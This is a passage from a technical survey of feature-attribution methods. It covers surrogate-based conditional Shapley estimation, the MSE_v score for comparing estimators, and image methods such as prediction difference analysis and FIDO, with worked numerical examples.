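$$E\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \;\leq\; \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(L - L^*)}$$

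Here $L$ is the explainer's loss, $L^*$ is the loss that the exact Shapley values would achieve, and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Reducing the loss therefore brings the scores closer to the exact Shapley values, but the limit can't be used as an error bar because $L^*$ is unknown. The limit also doesn't cover the surrogate's own errors, because the values $\phi$ are computed for the surrogate's $v(S)$.

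On the X-rays, deleting patches in the order of importance given by Covert and colleagues' method gave an average predicted probability of 0.307 for the correct class, compared with 0.537 for the best of ten other methods (lower is better). The same fine-tuned classifier supplied both $v(S)$ and these probabilities, which favours the method. On the photographs, their method still led with a separately trained evaluator, but several others beat it when a classifier was retrained on the images with patches deleted. Covert and colleagues think the shape and position of the deleted region revealed the object. After they retrained the classifier without information about patch positions, their method was again the best when only a few patches were missing.

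### An explainer made of simple parts

FastSHAP's explainer is a neural network whose score for one feature can depend on the whole input in complicated ways. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) instead uses an additive model, a sum of functions that each depend on one feature or a small group of features. The model is fitted to $v(S)$ using Kernel SHAP's weights, and its prediction for $S$ includes only the functions whose features are all in $S$. Each feature's Shapley value is the output of its own function plus an equal share of the output of each group function that includes it.

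For the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the functions are $3.8x_1$ for the first feature, $3.4x_2$ for the second and $-0.8x_1 - 2.4x_2$ for the joint part. For the input (1, 2), they equal 3.8, 6.8 and −5.6. Splitting the joint part equally between the features gives scores of 1 and 4, the same conditional Shapley values as before.

The joint part exists even though the model only adds its inputs. It corrects for the information the two features share, which the first two functions count twice. Single-feature functions can't represent this correction, so InstaSHAP needs groups when features are correlated. In simulations with ten features, InstaSHAP approximated the Shapley values more closely than FastSHAP. However, the simulated models were also additive with small groups, which gave InstaSHAP an advantage.

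Enouen and Liu also propose a check on any Shapley explanation. They argue that if an additive model can't match the original model's accuracy, the scores probably oversimplify the original model. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard network was right 65.0% of the time, and an additive model of single patches only 33.2%. On a tabular dataset for predicting tree species, a neural network reached 80.4% accuracy and an additive model of single features reached 72.4%. Allowing small groups of features raised the additive model to 82.2%.

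A large gap is a reasonable warning, though a badly trained additive model could also produce one. A small gap is less reassuring than Enouen and Liu suggest, because an additive model fits the linear example perfectly and the scores of 1 and 4 still do not show a joint part of −5.6.

### What a surrogate can get wrong

The squared-error identity gives the right $v(S)$ only if training reaches the minimum, and the loss alone doesn't show how far the surrogate is from that minimum. In the linear example, when only $x_1$ is known, a loss of 1 means an error of 0.64. In another dataset, where the unavoidable variance is 1, a perfect surrogate would have the same loss. The loss can still be used to rank surrogates for the same data, because the unavoidable variance is the same for all of them. But, as Chen and colleagues point out, the actual error is unknown outside very simple cases.

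The surrogate can be inaccurate for coalitions that rarely appear in training. If training draws each coalition size equally often, a particular patch out of 196 appears alone only once in about 38,600 draws. The surrogate's prediction for that patch alone therefore depends mostly on training with other coalitions, and the average loss can be low even if this prediction is poor. In the linear example, if the surrogate predicts 3 instead of 3.8 when only $x_1$ is known, the Shapley values become 0.6 and 4.4 instead of 1 and 4, but they still sum to 5.

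A surrogate can also get **sharp changes** in the model's output wrong. The salary model adds 9 at 20 years of experience. In data with many levels of experience, a smooth surrogate would spread that jump over the neighbouring years and give someone with 19 years part of the increase. Some smoothing is correct when experience is unknown, because averaging over its possible values blurs the jump, but the jump should stay sharp when experience is known. Olsen and Christensen found that TabPFN did worse when the explained model was a random forest, whose output changes in steps. They repeat earlier advice to choose a regression similar in type to the model being explained.

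A surrogate can also **learn the data's regularities instead of the model's**. It trains only on the explained model's outputs for real records, so two models that agree on all those records produce the same surrogate. With few records, its estimates depend heavily on its built-in assumptions, such as the patterns TabPFN learned from synthetic tables.

Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, go further by estimating attributions without running the model. They trained a network based on TabPFN on synthetic tables, each with a small model and its Shapley values. Given a new table, the network needs only the inputs and the model's predictions. They say that its estimates are true to the data but don't recover the values of any specific model. The estimates reflect the attributions that were most probable among the synthetic examples.

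The ExplainerPFN paper recommends its method for proprietary models that existing explainers can't query. But an ordinary surrogate doesn't need to query the model either if someone has already recorded its predictions. Conditional Shapley values depend only on the joint distribution of inputs and predictions, so they can be estimated from enough records. ExplainerPFN is more useful when there are too few records to fit a surrogate, but that is also when its estimates depend most on the synthetic tables it was trained on.

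A reviewer can inspect the examples an infiller completes and notice an implausible one, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. A surrogate returns only a number, so if $v(S)$ looks strange, the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the explained model or the surrogate is the cause.

Every new model needs a new surrogate, so some of the difference between two models' explanations could come from training the surrogates. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much. When Frye and colleagues trained each of their estimators ten times, the surrogate's accuracy varied less than the infiller's.

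### Fine-tuning the explained model instead

A developer can avoid needing a surrogate by training the model itself on randomly masked inputs from the start. If it is trained to predict labels, the model learns to estimate the probability of each class given the features present, and its output for a masked input serves as $v(S)$. Covert and colleagues obtained similar results with a transformer trained this way. This is the cleanest arrangement because every number in the explanation comes from the model that makes the decisions.

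Fine-tuning an existing model on masked inputs changes its parameters and may change its predictions for complete inputs too. Explaining the tuned model is therefore different from explaining the original. If a lender rejected an applicant using the original model, an explanation of the tuned one would describe a prediction that the lender didn't use.

A surrogate that starts as a copy of the model can cause a smaller version of this problem. In FastSHAP and the transformer work, $v(D)$ is the surrogate's output for the complete input, not the original model's. If the original gives a probability of 0.80 and the surrogate 0.74, the scores account for 0.74. Comparing the two outputs on complete inputs shows the gap. Setting $v(D)$ to 0.80 restores the total, but the Shapley formula then divides the missing 0.06 equally among all the features, whether or not they contributed to the gap.

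## Measuring which estimator is most accurate on tables

On real data nobody knows the true conditional $v(S)$, so nobody can check an estimate against it directly. The squared-error identity that justifies surrogates offers a way round this, because it holds for any estimate of $v(S)$, including one from a sampler. Frye and colleagues turned it into a score. The explainer takes records that played no part in fitting the estimator, runs the model on each complete record, and compares that output with the estimate from only some of its features. Later papers call the score MSE_v:

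$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{S}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\big)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of records and $N_S$ the number of coalitions, usually all except the empty and full ones. Lower is better.

### Why a perfect estimator doesn't score zero

Like a surrogate's training loss, MSE_v has an unavoidable part, the variation in the model's output among records with the same kept values. The table shows the size of this part for the linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, whose features have a correlation of 0.8.

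| Known feature | Squared gap, exact conditional values | Squared gap, marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ only | 0.36 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 3.24 | 9 |
| Average (MSE_v) | 1.8 | 5 |

The difference between the two scores, 3.2, is the average squared error of marginal removal as an estimate of the conditional values. Their ratio, about 2.8 (5 to 1.8), is meaningless because the exact values score 1.8 despite having no error. On real data, the exact values' score is unknown, so only differences between scores can be interpreted.

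A score near zero can mean that the scored records are also in the training data. A sampler that borrows values from similar rows can then find the record itself, copy its missing values and reproduce the full output exactly.

MSE_v also measures errors in $v(S)$, but users read the Shapley values, where those errors can cancel. With two features, the error in the first Shapley value is half the difference between the errors in $v(S)$ for the two single-feature coalitions. If an estimator puts both coalitions 1 too high, the Shapley values are still exactly right, but if it puts one 1 too high and the other 1 too low, each Shapley value is wrong by 1, even though MSE_v increases by the same amount in both cases.

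An estimator's score also depends on how coalitions are weighted. Frye and colleagues drew coalitions with the Shapley weights, but later studies count every coalition equally. With 14 features, the coalition containing only a given feature is then one of 16,382 equally weighted coalitions, even though what that feature adds when it comes first has a weight of 1/14 in its Shapley value. An estimator can therefore score well despite being inaccurate on the smallest coalitions.

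### Checking the score on simulated data

Simulated data allow a direct test, because the researcher chose the distribution and can sample from it. Olsen and colleagues, in their 2023 comparison, computed the true Shapley values this way and measured the mean absolute error (MAE) of each method:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\phi_j(x^{(i)}) - \hat\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|$$

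where $M$ is the number of features. MAE has a real zero and is in the same units as the explanation. Its weakness is that the simulated data may not resemble the data someone needs to explain.

In the team's simulations, methods with a low MSE_v also tended to have a low MAE. The relationship was close to linear, though the two measures didn't rank the methods identically. This is good support for using MSE_v on real data, but the simulations had only eight features, and the unequal treatment of small coalitions could matter more with 14.

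### An early ranking that later results reversed

Frye and colleagues used their score to compare marginal removal against an autoencoder and a surrogate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Marginal removal | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
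| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The minimum is unknown except for the drug data, where the team could compute the conditional answer directly. The minimum there was 0.0436. Subtracting it from each score leaves an error of 0.0198 for marginal removal, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The autoencoder's error was about half that of marginal removal, although its raw score was only 15% lower.

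The surrogate was the most accurate on all four datasets, as expected, since its training minimises this quantity. But Olsen and colleagues rebuilt Frye's surrogate and found it less accurate than their own autoencoder, VAEAC, on every real dataset they tried. On the census data, VAEAC scored 0.027 and Frye's surrogate scored 0.085, which was worse than the 0.041 for marginal removal.

The set-up may explain part of the reversal. To save time, Olsen and colleagues didn't tune the surrogate's settings on the real datasets. The surrogate also trained on coalitions drawn with the Shapley weights, while their version of MSE_v counts all coalitions equally. A second surrogate, which they trained on all coalitions equally often, scored better than the first on every dataset. It also had a lower MAE in most simulations, so its advantage didn't come only from training with the same weighting as MSE_v.

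### What the 2023 comparison found

The simulations used eight normally distributed features, with neighbouring features correlated at 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Each simulation had 1,000 training records and 250 predictions to explain. The models being explained ranged from a plain linear formula to sums of curves with interactions between pairs of features.

When the features were independent, marginal removal was among the most accurate methods, but it got steadily worse as the correlation rose. With correlated features, the samplers that assume a normal or nearly normal distribution were usually the most accurate, as expected, because their assumption was correct. On skewed Burr-distributed data, the Burr sampler came first instead, and VAEAC was generally second.

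Among methods that don't assume a distribution, conditional inference trees and VAEAC did best at low and moderate correlations. At high correlations, separate regressions for each coalition matched or beat them, especially projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. The rankings barely changed across training sets of 100 to 20,000 records, except that marginal removal looked relatively better with only 100.

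Speed depended on whether an estimator did most of its computation in advance or for each prediction. In one simulation, the Gaussian sampler took about 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, or nearly 9 seconds each, and spent most of that time running the model being explained. Projection pursuit regression took about 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 in half a second. Regressions therefore suit a lender who must explain every decision immediately.

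On real datasets, the samplers with a fixed distribution stayed competitive only on the diabetes data, which look roughly normal. The best method was usually a regression similar in form to the explained model. On a random forest that predicts red wine quality, separate random forests scored 0.071, compared with 0.093 for VAEAC and 0.118 for the Gaussian sampler.

### TabPFN on the same datasets

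In 2026, Olsen and Christensen reused these datasets, models and test records to evaluate TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tabular data. The table gives MSE_v. Its last column shows the best of six TabPFN variants that treat each coalition separately.

| Dataset (features) | Explained model | Marginal removal | VAEAC | Best earlier separate regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical only (7) | Projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
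| Abalone, all (8) | Projection pursuit | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.185 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | Linear | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Red wine (11) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income (14) | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN has the best score on the first three datasets, where the explained model is smooth. On the full abalone data, Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN improved on VAEAC's score by 3.3% and cut running time from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes. The percentage is not very informative because the scores include an unavoidable error of unknown size. If that minimum were 1.10, TabPFN would have removed almost half of VAEAC's avoidable error.

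The two times are also not directly comparable, because the 12 hours are processor time on a laptop and the 4 minutes are elapsed time on a graphics card. VAEAC was also unusually slow. Projection pursuit regression scored 1.185 on the same data in under 4 minutes of processor time. On the diabetes data, ordinary linear regression came within 0.001 of TabPFN's score in 2 seconds. TabPFN's main advantage on smooth models is that it requires no tuning and no choice of formula.

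On the last two datasets, where the explained models are made of trees, tree-based regressions did better. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse in such cases. This is fair for the census model, where TabPFN took at most three days and the best method took 35. But it isn't fair for the wine model, where the four TabPFN variants trained only on synthetic tables scored between 0.142 and 0.145, practically the same as marginal removal, while separate forests scored half that. The two variants also trained on real tables did somewhat better, at about 0.13. Olsen and Christensen acknowledge that those real tables could have included some of the test datasets, but expect little effect because the training was for predicting the original outcomes.

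The census scores rest on only 162 test records, so a difference such as 0.026 against 0.029 may not be reliable.

One version of the direct variant, which marks the removed columns as missing, scored 0.449 on the diabetes data and 0.245 on the wine data, both far worse than marginal removal. Using masked example rows recovered most of the lost accuracy. The variant that handles one coalition size at a time scored 1.175 on the full abalone data, better than any method from the earlier comparison.

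### What a confidence interval covers

MSE_v compares estimators but does not give a margin of error for an explanation. The standard deviations that *shapr* prints for its Shapley values reflect only the random choice of coalitions, though they are easy to mistake for such a margin. An explanation that uses every coalition has none of this uncertainty, even if its sampler is badly wrong.

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* provides intervals for a different quantity, a feature's importance across the whole population. It replaces the value function with

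$$V(S) = -E\big[(f(X) - v(S))^2\big]$$

which is the unavoidable part of MSE_v for that coalition, with a minus sign. A feature is important if knowing it makes the output easier to predict.

In the linear example, $V$ is −14.8 with nothing known, −0.36 with $x_1$, −3.24 with $x_2$ and 0 with both. The importances are 8.84 for $x_1$ and 5.96 for $x_2$, which add up to the output's variance of 14.8. The conditional Shapley values for the input (1, 2) were 1 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, which reverses the ranking of the two features. An interval around the importance of 5.96 doesn't measure how accurate the Shapley value of 4 is for that input.

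The method fits a Gaussian copula to two-thirds of the records, estimates each remaining record's contribution to the importance, and repeats with a different third held out until it has covered every record. The estimate is the average contribution, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Random error in a gap makes its square too large on average, and with 20 draws the excess is a twentieth of the output's variance given the kept features. To remove this excess, the method splits the draws into two independent batches of ten and multiplies the gaps from the two batches.

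The interval accounts for random variation in which records the researcher collected, but it assumes that error in the estimated distribution is small by comparison. That assumption failed when features were dependent. The earlier coverage of 91% to 96% was for independent features. When two features had a correlation of 0.6, the 95% intervals contained the true values 93% and 78% of the time. At 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%, and more data didn't help. Fitting a Gaussian copula to features with a different kind of dependence gave coverage of 80% and 88%. The paper recommends reporting one importance for a group of features with correlations of about 0.9 or more, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data.

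So the intervals are least reliable for strongly dependent features, which are the main reason to use conditional removal. A significant result also does not show that the model uses a feature. In another simulation, the model ignored a feature that had a correlation of 0.8 with one it used. The conditional interval for the ignored feature excluded zero in all 60 runs, which is correct under conditional removal, while the marginal interval excluded zero in 5%.

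For marginal removal, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* derives confidence intervals for the average absolute and average squared Shapley value, the usual summaries of importance across a dataset. These Shapley values describe the true relationship between features and outcome, which the method estimates from data, rather than one particular model. The paper also mentions an earlier method for a single input's marginal values, which needs more data for the same precision. For one person's conditional Shapley values, a practical check is to refit the estimator on resampled records and see how much the scores change, though the resulting range has no guaranteed coverage.

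### Choosing an estimator

Olsen and colleagues present their recommendations as guidance, not fixed rules. Combined with the TabPFN results, they suggest this procedure for conditional removal:

1. **Count the features.** Up to about ten, fit a separate regression for each coalition. Beyond that the cost climbs quickly: separate forests took 9 hours of processor time on the wine data, with 11 features, and 98 days on the much larger census data, with 14. For bigger tables, use VAEAC or a shared surrogate, or give related features one joint score. When the explainer samples coalitions, *shapr* can keep adding them until the Shapley values' standard deviations are small compared with the spread of the values, for example 1%.
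2. **Check the feature types.** For numerical features that look roughly normal, try the Gaussian sampler, and for skewed ones the copula. If all features are categorical with few categories, count how often each combination occurs. For a mixture, use conditional inference trees, VAEAC or a regression that accepts categories.
3. **Match the regression to the model.** Try projection pursuit or TabPFN for a smooth model, and random forests or boosted trees for a model made of trees.
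4. **Score the candidates.** Compute MSE_v for at least one sampler, one regression and marginal removal, using the same held-out records and coalitions, and keep the method with the lowest score. If no candidate clearly beats marginal removal, test whether the features can predict one another. If they can't, marginal removal is good enough. If they can, try a different type of estimator, since on the wine data most TabPFN variants only matched marginal removal while separate forests halved its score.

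## Sampling image patches: prediction difference analysis

A Gaussian sampler for tables needs the covariance of every pair of features. A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, so its covariance matrix would have more than 11 billion distinct entries. Prediction difference analysis makes conditional removal practical for images by removing one small patch at a time and filling it in based on the pixels immediately around it.

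Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the method in 2008 for single features. To estimate the probability of class $c$ without feature $i$, they average the classifier's output over the values $v$ that the feature could take:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i},\, x_i = v)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The formula describes conditional removal, but in practice they used marginal removal, replacing the first factor with $p(x_i = v)$, the overall frequency of the value $v$ for that feature in the data.

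### Weight of evidence

The score, called the weight of evidence, is the change in log-odds, with logarithms to base 2 so that the unit is the bit:

$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "cat", and the average falls to 0.6 when the ears are unknown. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the ears' weight of evidence is log₂(9) − log₂(1.5), or about 2.58 bits. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 is the same change in probability but only about 1.81 bits. A negative score means the classifier assigns the class a higher probability without the feature.

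Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds. The method therefore replaces each probability $p$ with $(pN + 1)/(N + K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. For a classifier trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, this limits the odds of any prediction to about 1,280 to 1.

Covert and colleagues point out that this is the drop from removing one feature, $v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$, computed with log-odds instead of probabilities.

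### Sliding a patch across the image

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to images. They removed square patches because they expected a network to tolerate the loss of a single pixel, and they sampled the missing pixels conditionally. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a patch of $k \times k$ pixels and a larger patch of $l \times l$ pixels around it. For photographs, they usually set $k$ to 10 and $l$ to 14.
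2. Draw new values for the small patch from a Gaussian, given the remaining pixels of the larger patch.
3. Insert these values into the image and run the classifier. Do this ten times and average the predicted probabilities.
4. Compute the weight of evidence and add it to the total of every pixel in the small patch.
5. Move the patch by one pixel and repeat. At the end, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

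With 2 × 2 patches, a pixel away from the edge lies in four of them. If their weights are 2.6, 1.8, 0.4 and 0 bits, the pixel's score is their average, 1.2 bits. With 10 × 10 patches, it is the average over 100 patches.

Sampling from nearby pixels alone assumes that a pixel depends most strongly on its neighbours, so that a red pixel is unlikely in the middle of a clear blue sky. It also assumes that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image, so one Gaussian works for every position and each photograph supplies many training patches. For a 14 × 14 colour patch, the Gaussian has 588 variables and about 173,000 distinct covariances. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports estimating them from around 25,000 ImageNet patches.

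With these settings, the known pixels form a frame only two pixels wide around the patch. The pixels in the middle of the patch are five pixels from the nearest known pixel, and the frame may not show whether the patch belongs to a face or a lawn.

### What conditional sampling changed

Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with marginal sampling, which fills the patch with pixels from the same place in other photographs. Marginal sampling might therefore replace a patch of sky with part of a kitchen. Under conditional sampling, a patch scores highly only if it affects the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

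Conditional sampling produced maps that were more concentrated on the object than those from marginal sampling. In a photograph of a saxophone, marginal sampling had given high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. But the team compared the maps by eye, on images chosen from a small set, and a map that follows the object's outline isn't necessarily more faithful, because a classifier can rely on the background. The team's maps suggested that one of their networks used the sky to recognise a balloon.

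### Photographs and brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues explained three ImageNet classifiers, taking on average 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG on a graphics card. Running the network takes most of that time. A 10 × 10 patch has 46,225 positions in a 224 × 224 image, so ten samples at each position require 462,250 predictions. In *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, Zhou and Kainz (2018) allowed one patch per pixel, which gives 501,760 predictions, and estimated that VGG would need about 172 minutes on their hardware.

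They also criticised the use of only ten samples, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues had seen no significant difference with more. Both positions are reasonable. If the ten predictions for a patch vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its weight of evidence has a standard error of about 0.4 bits, but averaging over overlapping patches removes much of this noise from the final map.

A patch can have a negative score because it supports a rival class, since the probabilities of all classes sum to 1. When GoogLeNet correctly recognised a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the prediction but parts of its body counted against it. The second most probable class was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues think the network took the white body as evidence for that class. To separate support for rival classes from direct evidence against the correct one, they also explained the class scores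 that the network computes before converting them to probabilities. For a photograph of an elephant, the maps of these scores were similar for three kinds of elephant, whereas the maps of the probabilities showed that the network used the ears to tell them apart.

The second experiment used brain scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The team trained a logistic regression on 12 slices of each scan, using 70 people from each group, and the model classified 69.3% of cases correctly in cross-validation. They removed cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 points and conditioned on surrounding cubes of 7 × 7 × 7, which took about half an hour per scan on an ordinary processor. Because brain scans are aligned, position matters more than in photographs. Conditioning on rough location as well made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

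The resulting maps were specific to each patient and less scattered than a plot of the regression's weights, a common alternative in neuroscience. Some of the smoothness comes from averaging over up to 27 overlapping cubes, whereas the alternative plots each weight on its own. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no medical validity for the maps. The classifier is wrong in three cases out of ten, so a highlighted region may reveal little about the disease.

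### A Gaussian can't generate an object

A Gaussian sampler can generate values where no real data lie, on images as well as tables. If a patch covers a bird's eye, plausible replacements include another eye or plain feathers, but Gaussian samples vary around one average patch and contain neither a clear eye nor the detailed texture of feathers. Zhou and Kainz call the Gaussian a poor model of natural images. They add that a small frame leaves out the wider scene, which can change what a patch means.

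The filled image can therefore still be off-manifold. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, warn that the new pixels may introduce evidence. If they happen to resemble part of another class, they can lower the probability themselves, and the map wrongly shows the drop as an effect of removing the original pixels.

### Predictable patches lose their importance

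Zintgraf and colleagues expected a better generative model to reduce the scores of predictable pixels even further, and they regarded this as an improvement. Whether it is one depends on what the reader wants to know, as a linear model shows. If the model multiplies feature $j$ by $\beta_j$, the drop in its output from conditionally removing that feature is

$$\beta_j\,\big(x_j - E[x_j \mid x_{\setminus j}]\big)$$

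So the score depends on how far the feature is from the value that the other features predict. If a normally distributed feature has a correlation of 0.99 with its only neighbour, its typical score is 14% of what marginal removal would give, even though the model uses it just as much. With perfect correlation, the score is zero.

In *PredDiff*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) see this as a strength. Because all other features stay known, the method, unlike conditional Shapley values, satisfies the dummy property for the model even with conditional sampling. If the sampler is accurate, a nonzero score is evidence that the model uses the feature.

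But a score of zero is not evidence that the model ignores the patch. In the earlier example of a model that returns $x_1$ while $x_2$ always matches it, both features score zero. A patch of zebra stripes that continues the surrounding pattern can also score zero. A better sampler makes this more likely. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) found that a learned inpainter often completes a partly covered object, and the probability then falls less.

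### Evidence in two places

Removing one patch at a time also fails when another part of the image provides the same evidence, even if the two parts are statistically independent. In the earlier example, both alarms score zero for this reason. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the expression "1 OR 1" to make the same objection to the 2008 method.

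Gu and Tresp demonstrated the problem by running five image classifiers on a photograph of two zebras. They removed a zebra's head from one copy and part of a body from each of two others. The probability of "zebra" barely changed. VGG16's fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 without the head, and DenseNet's rose from 0.9805 to 0.9900 without one of the body parts.

Gu and Tresp's figures overstate the problem somewhat because they measure differences in probability. In log-odds, VGG16's small fall is about 2.3 bits, almost as much as the fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The correction for extreme probabilities reduces VGG16's fall to about 0.5 bits. Gu and Tresp also tried the class scores that come before the probabilities, which don't flatten out near 1, but this didn't always solve the problem. So part of the effect comes from the probability scale, but some of it is real redundancy.

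Gu and Tresp classify each patch on its own, enlarged to the size of a full image, and credit the rest of the image with whatever probability is missing. This needs no sampler and cut the time for VGG16 from 87 minutes to 43 seconds. However, the classifier must be able to recognise an enlarged fragment, and they say the method is unsuitable for networks trained on centred images such as handwritten digits.

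Blücher and colleagues keep the original method and add an interaction score for pairs, which compares the drop in the prediction from removing two parts together with the drops from removing each one alone. In "1 OR 1", removing either value alone causes no drop, because the other still makes the result 1. If each removed value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, removing both lowers the average result to ¾, and the pair's interaction accounts for the whole drop of ¼.

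Choosing which pairs to test is difficult because an image divided into 50 regions has 1,225 of them. In their image experiments, Blücher and colleagues mostly started from the regions with the highest individual scores and searched for regions to pair with them. That search can miss two fully redundant regions, because both have individual scores of zero. Testing pairs is also not enough if the same evidence appears three times.

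### What later methods kept

Later methods mostly still average the prediction over plausible values and compare the result with the original prediction. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) builds on this prediction difference, and other researchers have applied weight of evidence to words.

Zhou and Kainz made the calculation up to ten times faster by replacing the ordinary mean of the probabilities with a normalised geometric mean. For the earlier example of two completions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this gives 0.75 instead of 0.7. The geometric mean allows them to average the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Averages also pass exactly through a network's linear layers, so much of the averaging can happen earlier in the network, which saves repeated runs. However, this changes the value function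 slightly, and the nonlinear layers may add further error.

Blücher and colleagues' method works with different samplers, and they used a variational autoencoder for handwritten digits. They point out that the sampler has to fill only a small gap, whereas Shapley values also require completing images that are almost entirely missing. The digit scores were close to their final values within 50 model runs per score, while sampled Shapley values were still noisy after hundreds.

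Blücher and colleagues also replaced log-odds with the logarithm of the probability, so the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 becomes log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits. They did this because two parts of an input that are independent within each class should have no interaction. If the sampler fills the two parts independently, log-probabilities meet this requirement but log-odds don't. However, log-probabilities are less sensitive when the classifier is almost certain. VGG16's fall from 0.9999 to 0.9995 would be less than 0.001 bits. They recommend recalibrating overconfident classifiers first, which helps with the scale but not with redundant evidence.

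In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) kept the log-odds and the conditional sampling. They replaced the Gaussian with a learned inpainter and, instead of sliding a patch across the image, searched over masks that can each cover several separate regions.

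## Filling masked image regions with generative models

An inpainter is a neural network trained to fill holes in images. It can fill holes of any shape, so explanation methods can test regions of any shape. There are far too many possible regions to test them all, so Chang and colleagues search for a suitable one with a method called FIDO, short for "fill in the dropout".

### How FIDO searches for a region

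1. Give every pixel a dropout rate, the probability of removing it. All rates start at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of masks, each of which keeps or removes every pixel at random according to its rate.
3. For each mask, let the inpainter fill the removed pixels using the kept ones.
4. Run the classifier on the filled images. Compute a loss from its log-odds for the class and the size of the region.
5. Adjust the dropout rates to reduce the loss, then repeat with new masks, for 300 batches in total.

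The final rates form the map. Step 5 uses gradients, which a mask of zeros and ones doesn't provide, so the optimisation approximates each mask with values close to 0 or 1 that change smoothly with the rates. FIDO therefore needs the classifier's gradients as well as its outputs. It took about a minute per image on one graphics card, far less than prediction difference analysis.

The loss depends on the question. Let $z_u$ be 1 if pixel $u$ stays and 0 if the inpainter replaces it. Let $\phi(x,z)$ be the filled image and $s$ the classifier's log-odds for the class. The smallest deletion region is the smallest one whose removal destroys the prediction, and FIDO finds it by minimising

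$$E_z\Big[s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u (1-z_u)\Big]$$

The smallest supporting region is the smallest one that preserves the prediction when the inpainter replaces everything else. Here FIDO minimises

$$E_z\Big[-s(\phi(x,z)) + \lambda \sum_u z_u\Big]$$

Chang and colleagues print the two size penalties the other way round, which would favour large regions under their definition of $z$. The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty per pixel. At their usual value of 0.001, keeping another 1,000 pixels is worthwhile only if it raises the log-odds by more than 1, for example by raising the probability from 50% to 73%.

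The two objectives treat redundant evidence differently. In the earlier photograph of two zebras, a deletion region would have to cover both animals, while a supporting region needs to cover only one. A map of the supporting region can therefore leave out the other zebra, even though the classifier would respond to it just as strongly.

Chang and colleagues used the supporting region in most of their experiments because deletion maps contained more stray marks. They suspect that deletion is too easy because, with 1,000 classes, there are 999 ways to lower the probability of the correct one, and small, meaningless changes to the image can be enough.

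### What FIDO's tests measured

Chang and colleagues compared six fillers: the mean colour, a blur, random colours, the average of nearby kept pixels, a variational autoencoder and an inpainter called CA-GAN. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, they measured the proportion of each map that fell outside the box people had drawn around the object. This proportion was lowest with CA-GAN. The measure is only a rough test of accuracy, because a classifier may also use the object's surroundings. For one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted the net around the fish, which the classifier may well have used.

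Another test replaced pixels in 1,533 correctly classified photographs in order of their scores, and counted how many replacements were needed to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. Maps made with CA-GAN required the fewest replacements. CA-GAN also supplied the replacement pixels, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured those maps. They point out that the maps made with nearby averages and the autoencoder, which did not have this advantage, also required fewer replacements than the maps made with simple fillers.

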